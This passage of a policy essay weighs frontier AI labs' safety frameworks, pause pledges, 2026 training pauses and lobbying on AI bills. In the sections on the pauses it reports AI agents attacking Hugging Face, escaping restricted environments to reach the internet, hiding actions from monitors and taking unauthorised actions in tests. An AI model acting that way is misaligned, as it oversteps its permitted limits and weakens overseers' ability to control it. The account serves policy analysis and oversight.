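Anthropic's case for staying depends on its example making other companies safer, and the best evidence that it does is the spread of safety frameworks. In these documents, companies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they will need if their models acquire them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and by March 2025 METR had counted 12 published frameworks.

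Rivals clearly adopted the practice, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence on them. METR's researchers had helped develop the idea and urged several companies to use it. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI might have written its framework without Anthropic's, though probably not so soon or in such a similar form. A similar framework also doesn't guarantee equally strict safeguards.

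The promise about embedded evaluators is a clearer case, because Altman made it within days of Amodei making the same promise, and in direct response to him. By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. When he published his second essay on the 30th, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Matching a rival's expensive delay takes more commitment than replying to its proposals.

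Mowshowitz likes Amodei's habit of having recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, but thinks it could mislead those companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever practice Anthropic is proud of, so the rejected company may overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. He thinks the effect is still usually good.

Good practices have also spread from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" about the risks of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic now publishes similar reports for its models. Weaker standards can spread too. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy rested on a similar worry about careless rivals. If careful companies can loosen their rules because of careless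 ones, the least careful frontier developer has some influence over the others' rules.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos models is the nearest thing to a trial of what a careful leading developer can achieve by holding back. In February 2026 Anthropic had this new class of models, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws on its own, and that it had given the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. It made models of this class generally available only in June, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

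Anthropic withheld the model from ordinary customers but continued to use it and to train others. Even so, the delay probably set the company back. Amodei wrote in October that it had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog also quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

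OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. That spring, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. A competitor was selling a comparable model, with its own safeguards, while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back. Chinese developers were further behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, written months later, estimated that their best models were six and a half months behind the American ones and predicted that they would have one as good as Mythos within months.

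Defenders seem to have used the time well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Disclosing a flaw usually means the maker has a repair ready or is working on one. But customers still have to install it, and attackers can use the disclosure to target anyone who hasn't. Some of the June disclosures may have come from people using other companies' models. Nobody has counted the attacks the restriction prevented, which would be the best measure of its value.

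Anthropic can reasonably claim that a less careful company in the lead might have sold Mythos to everybody in February, leaving defenders with no head start. Critics can answer that Anthropic created the capability, and that without Anthropic, attackers and defenders might not have had it until GPT-5.5, about two months later. Whether the world was safer for having Mythos early in careful hands depends on how quickly OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic as a competitor, and on whether OpenAI would have run a programme like Glasswing. We can't settle either question from one case, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the spring of 2026 without Anthropic.

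Restricting access also suits some dangers better than others. A software flaw can be repaired, so a few weeks' warning is valuable, and Anthropic could share the dangerous tool with the people who needed protection from it. Restricting access would help much less against a pathogen with no vaccine. If the danger were a model that might escape human control, the people using it inside the company would be exposed first.

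### Scientists who gave up dangerous work

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he asked to leave. Intelligence officers, who suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why, so he said that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb's development. Thousands of people at the laboratory kept working, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

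Rotblat is the best historical example for anyone who thinks leaving is futile, but he had to leave in secret, so nobody else at Los Alamos could follow his example. His influence began years later, when he could speak freely. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

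In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat tried to explain why the other scientists had stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. They had joined a race against Germany, and most kept working after Germany dropped out. This is an uncomfortable precedent for companies that say they build AI only because of their rivals, since they too may find other reasons to continue once the rivals are gone.

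Biologists jointly paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA techniques let them join genes from different species, and some worried that bacteria carrying the wrong genes would escape and make people ill. Paul Berg of Stanford had already put off an experiment with a tumour virus after another biologist warned him. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most. Many laboratories could have continued, but as far as anyone knows, they all complied.

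The scientists who paused lost some months of work on a few kinds of experiment. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the research could resume under safety precautions that increased with the risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, turned these precautions into rules for its grants the next year. The accidents that Berg's group had feared didn't happen, and officials later relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than the group had thought.

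Mirror life is the most recent case. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Scientists might one day build bacteria in which both are reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work.

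Only a few groups had the necessary skills, and they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. By stopping, they gave up a promising line of research but hardly any money. They could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Nobody is known to have built a mirror bacterium since, but that is weak evidence that the warning had an effect, because nobody expected one so soon.

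| | Atomic bomb, 1944 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leading groups stop together? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could most of the useful work continue? | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, since companies could still sell existing models |
| Were large profits at stake? | No | Not yet | No | Yes |
| Could a funder or government enforce a halt? | Yes, but it wanted the bomb | Partly, through grants | Partly, through grants | Partly, through laws and control of chips |

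AI developers share some of the biologists' advantages. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, their leaders know one another, and many of their own researchers have warned of the risk. But developers also face Rotblat's disadvantage, because a government that believes it is in a race wants the work to continue. They also have more money to lose than the biologists did. Berg's colleagues postponed experiments that might have earned them papers and prizes, whereas Anthropic would have to give up a business that brings in tens of billions of dollars a year.

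Both groups of biologists also stopped before they had anything to sell. Genentech, the first big company based on recombinant DNA, wasn't founded until 1976, and nobody sells mirror bacteria. The equivalent moment for large language models was probably around 2019, when OpenAI had little revenue and few rivals were willing to spend as much. An agreement then among the few people interested in scaling would have required giving up much less than one today, but they would have had far weaker evidence of danger to show anyone who refused to join.

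## Promises to pause and the pauses that took place

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the time, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no products to sell, and it worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for safety precautions.

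Under the clause, OpenAI would have put its staff and computers at a rival's disposal, but work on AGI would have continued. This could still have made the race safer, since in most versions of the Oxford model, teams cut fewer corners when there are fewer of them. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was ahead, and it has never publicly named one that qualified. OpenAI also claimed in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which gave it a reason to keep racing.

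*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list for OpenAI in April, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that it no longer mentioned stepping aside. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to make sure it had "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further." He was describing something like a joint pause, but he gave no trigger for it and didn't commit OpenAI to stop. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but gave no reason for dropping the clause about stepping aside.

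Anthropic's promise was more direct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. More capable models would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models "and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build more powerful systems than it could make safe under these rules. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for the highest levels, and admitted that this was like "building the airplane while flying it".

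Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made a similar promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), each company would define the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that threshold, it agreed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise contains no exception for companies with careless rivals. However, nobody can enforce it, and a company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop.

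OpenAI added such an exception to its own rules in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The judgement about overall risk is the weakest of these conditions. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make pathogens, a second such model may add little danger, but a company with a model to sell has a financial incentive to reach that conclusion.

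The same framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model at the highest risk level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had to apply this rule sixteen months later.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In its policy of May 2025, Anthropic still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model above a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment with a version that relies on public safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular reports about the risks of its models.

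The new policy also has an appendix on competitors, which Anthropic kept in the 8 July revision. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) explains that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition will often excuse Anthropic from pausing.

A conditional promise of this kind can still delay development for a while. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and pauses. The frontier stays where it is until the next company catches up, perhaps four months later. Then no company has a significant lead, so none has to pause. Even if every company adopted the rule and kept it, the delay would last about as long as the leader's head start, whereas the old promise, as written, had no such limit.

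Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its pledge was that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone, which is also the reason it gives for staying in business. Shapero (2026) adds in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks Anthropic had hoped for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." A board member wrote of no longer wanting to bind the company in advance.

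Critics mostly objected to the loss of a rule that could force a stop. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, said "The brake was gone." It complained that Anthropic had replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it, but conceded that Kaplan was "not wrong about the logic."

In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's new policy, one commenter called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". The commenter argued that if the company had always meant to pause only when others did the same, it could have written that in 2023. This is a fair complaint about the first version of the policy, which could be loosened substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. It is less fair to the second version, from October 2024, which had a footnote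 allowing Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Readers who missed the footnote could reasonably have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

Others never expected a long pause. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong post about the original rules, thought people had read too much into them. The rules might require Anthropic to pause for a while, but the commenter doubted that the pause would last until its safeguards were good enough for more powerful models.

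### Candour, bad faith or a badly designed promise

Someone who realises they won't keep a promise should say so right away. Anthropic did something similar by announcing and explaining its change to the pause promise before any public sign that the promise had come due.

A company acting in bad faith would probably have kept the old text. Anthropic wrote the standards and judged its own compliance, so it could have waited until a dangerous model was ready and then declared its safeguards adequate. It had already adjusted a standard at a convenient time in May 2025. Eight days before releasing the first model that needed its third safety level, it narrowed that level's security requirements so they no longer covered some of its own insiders. Openly dropping the promise in 2026 was more honest than doing that again with a more dangerous model.

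But the friend's early warning helps because you can call a taxi instead. Other companies had made similar promises, but those didn't bind Anthropic, and people had relied on Anthropic's word. Recruits chose the company partly for its safety practices. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research centre that studies AI policy, notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic released itself from its promise, though ordinarily only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it.

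Anthropic's promise to pause was flawed because the company kept the power to release itself from it. Ulysses, by contrast, could listen to the Sirens because his crew had tied him to the mast and had orders to ignore him if he begged them to let him go. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a ruler can't be subject to his own laws, because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound." A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company badly wants to break it, so someone else has to be able to enforce it.

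Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise was also foreseeable. Its founders expected others to build frontier models whether or not Anthropic did, so they should have seen that a unilateral pause might look self-defeating when the time came. In 2023 they hoped governments would step in by then, but the policy should have included a plan in case governments didn't. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to stop for a fixed period, or to publish its evidence of danger and call for everyone to halt. Either promise would have sounded less impressive than an open-ended one but been easier to believe.

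The promise therefore seems more likely to have been badly designed than made in bad faith. Anthropic was candid when it gave the promise up, but by then it had received credit for making it for more than two years. It has since added some outside scrutiny. In April, for instance, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, request external reviews of its risk reports. The reviewers can't stop a training run, though their findings could embarrass the company.

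Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused under its old promise. Within six months of dropping the promise, it had paused some of its training anyway, and so had OpenAI.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August 2026, the first time it had paused any part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two triggers: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents in July, and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

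Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. The company continued smaller training runs and tests, and it did not announce a halt to pretraining or stop selling its existing models.

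OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures for them. It did estimate that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, under the system's rules, staff are expected to pause whatever caused a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic's new policy, by contrast, gives its leaders reasons not to pause.

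On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level, at which its own framework required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It drew up stricter requirements, continued the Astra work that met them, and put a "significant number" of other tasks on hold. This fits the framework if the new safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI judged that itself. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

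Another pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the training run involved and said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August, which covered only certain kinds of training and research.

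The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, three weeks later.

OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and testing into an "offline world" and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there was a more difficult route.

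The 11 days were useful, but the flaws that the agents found had survived a month of hardening after the July attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also discovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Better containment also doesn't make a model less likely to try to escape. That is a problem for alignment research, and solving it will probably take much longer than 11 days.

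Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. That protected customers and anyone the model might have harmed while working for them, but OpenAI still had the model.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

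On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause that covered outside cyber evaluations and the riskier kinds of RL training.

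Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards. This makes the incidents less alarming as a guide to what customers' models would do, but more alarming as evidence of what happens inside laboratories, where models without safeguards are common.

Anthropic also stopped work that would have made it money. It moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams paused developing new features. Pretraining researchers switched to safeguards and security. Teams could return to their old jobs only after meeting security criteria, which makes this a better design than a pause with a fixed end date. However, Anthropic set the criteria and decided when teams had met them.

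Axios remarks that "neither is stopping", and both companies did continue much of their work. They told the public about their summer pauses only after much of the stopping was over. The pauses may well have overlapped, since both followed incidents in July, but a pause can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it. If each company had announced its pause at the start and let METR confirm it, they might have learned whether either would pause for longer if the other did too.

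### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until January, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. No particular accident prompted the delay. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety," according to WPXI, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

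Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Epoch AI's index supports him. A model has typically stayed in first place there for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose most of that time by delaying a release for six. The delay slows dangerous AI much less, by two or three days in Lifland's estimate, because the company's other research continues. Anthropic may therefore be making a real commercial sacrifice for a small gain in safety, unless it uses the six weeks to make the next model considerably safer.

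The public can't check how much time Anthropic is giving up. Companies reschedule training for many reasons, such as late chips or unfinished data, and only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started. If it would have started in mid-December anyway, it gives up two or three weeks rather than six. Embedded evaluators could look at the original schedule.

Anthropic also kept selling Claude, and on the day of the announcement its shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45. Critics can fairly question whether a delay that made the company's owners richer was a sacrifice. But a single day's price is poor evidence of what the delay cost. Investors may have been relieved that it was only six weeks, or welcomed something else in Amodei's essay. His sincerity should be judged by the cost he expected when he made the decision, and he couldn't have been sure that the price would rise.

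The other step is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, which is meant as a start on limiting recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposed for all developers. Amodei presented the voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time."

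In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he ought to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström revised the speed Amodei wanted to slow to from 50 to 85.

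Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and the point where Anthropic could no longer control its systems. Six 14-day waits under Anthropic's rule would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for six waits of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed law.

Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that no progress happens during each wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model. If a new model would let them work twice as fast, then in 14 days with the old one they would do what would have taken 7 days with the new one, so each wait would delay them by 7 days and six waits by 42. If the new model would make them only 25% faster, each wait would delay them by less than 3 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when new models speed up research the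 most, which is when a delay would be most useful.

Anthropic also has room to interpret the rule. It decides which models advance the frontier and when their training is complete, and a lot of research could improve both safety and capability. If it would have spent the first week testing a new model anyway, the rule adds only a week.

Amodei can defend the gap between 14 and 90 days. A company that waited three months with each model while its rivals didn't would soon lose a lead of a few months, whereas a law would delay its rivals too. Häggström rejects this distinction because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). His principle is persuasive if Anthropic's delay would delay the catastrophe. If a rival would cause it on the same date anyway, waiting would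 achieve little by itself, and the case for SURA depends on how many people Anthropic would alarm by stopping.

Amodei also defends Anthropic more broadly by pointing to its record. He says it has given up revenue and parts of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission, and his best example is the restricted release of Mythos. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

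Legal and commercial pressure is most likely to explain the pauses that followed incidents. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had to consider lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers, so it would probably have stopped some training even if nobody there feared extinction. A precautionary pause is harder to explain this way and is somewhat better evidence of concern about future systems. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two, because OpenAI acted on bad test results before any public harm, but releasing a model that ignored its limits would also have been bad for business.

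| Kind | What the company held back | Trigger | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an incident | OpenAI: RL training of its latest models for release, summer 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra was at the Critical level | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and sales |
| After an incident | Anthropic: riskier training and new product features, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by models in cyber tests | Several weeks | Security work and sales |
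| After an incident | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, ending 1 October | Tests of its own defences, and sales |
| Precautionary, after bad test results | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its limits | No new date reported | Sales of earlier models |
| Precautionary | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Other research and sales |
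| Precautionary | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Completion of the model's training | 14 days each time | Research with older models, and other uses of the new one |

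## What developers have lobbied for and against

A six-week delay binds only the company that chooses it, but a law could also bind its rivals. Since 2024, developers have had several chances to support or oppose such laws.

### California and New York

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The first serious test of developers' stated support for regulation came the next year with SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or damage of $500 million.

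OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, arguing that it would drive companies out of the state and that such rules should come from Congress. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI over safety, wrote of its chief executive, Sam Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for a weaker version, in which the state could not punish a developer before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

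This episode is the critics' best evidence, because SB 1047 would have put real limits on all of these companies and needed only the governor's signature to become law. OpenAI's preference for a federal law was reasonable in principle, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires much less. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the state cannot stop them from releasing a model. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement helped the bill, but Anthropic gave up little by making it, since it already published most of what the law requires. OpenAI instead urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps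 to fund, lobbied against the bill.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said that during the campaign OpenAI subpoenaed his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against the company. That may explain why OpenAI wanted information from Encode, but it hardly explains why it needed Calvin's messages about SB 53.

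The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's Jack Clark called it too broad and worried about fines for small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it.

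*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that across the states the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies were already doing became law. Amodei has defended Anthropic's support for modest measures as realistic, writing in June 2026 that few policymakers had been willing to do more, so safety advocates had concentrated on transparency, export controls and other steps that would make a faster response possible later.

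### Who should be allowed to regulate

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter, became the main dispute in 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for preemption. That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging the Senate to adopt it.

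Amodei criticized the freeze in the New York Times. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he asked instead for a national rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods and release criteria. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then sought part of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

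OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, complained in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI had described preemption of state law in far more detail than the tests, danger thresholds and independent assessors its plan would need to work. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) said Congress should override state law only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only on the specific matters the new law covered. The company also wanted mandatory outside evaluation and some way for the government to block dangerous models, though it offered a range of options rather than choosing one.

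### Lobbying and elections

Federal lobbying reports list amounts and bill numbers, but not what the lobbyists asked for. Meta reported spending about $26 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in California promoting policies that favour building data centres, so not all of its lobbying was for restraint.

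Political donations are easier to interpret because the recipients have declared aims. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, supports light national rules and opposes candidates who favour strict state ones. Its main backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. The Brockmans gave $25 million that year. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but it is hard to see a company president's donation as purely private when it funds efforts to defeat people who regulate the company.

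Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. That was a large political donation but less than a tenth of 1% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors the same month. Meta put $65 million into its own committees, then took back $25 million before the November elections, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. Meta may have changed its position on regulation or decided the money wasn't helping.

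### Anthropic's draft bill

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal regulation of AI proposed so far. The bill would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, the government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

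On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the thresholds match those in California's laws.

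But California uses those thresholds mainly to decide what companies must plan for and report. Using them to decide when a government may intervene is more restrictive, especially with the word "imminent". Officials who found that a model could probably help someone build a biological weapon next year might have to wait until somebody looked likely to build one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes further obstacles. The court would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that evaluators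 would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It went further than the FRONTIER Act by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is under existing law. Nate Soares agreed. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework, so by the company's own standard it shouldn't have overridden any state law.

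Bullock was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable", credited Anthropic with doing more than other frontier developers, and praised the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information. The draft also addressed the danger of AI systems automating AI research. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, when a bill written after the summer's incidents should have been stronger.

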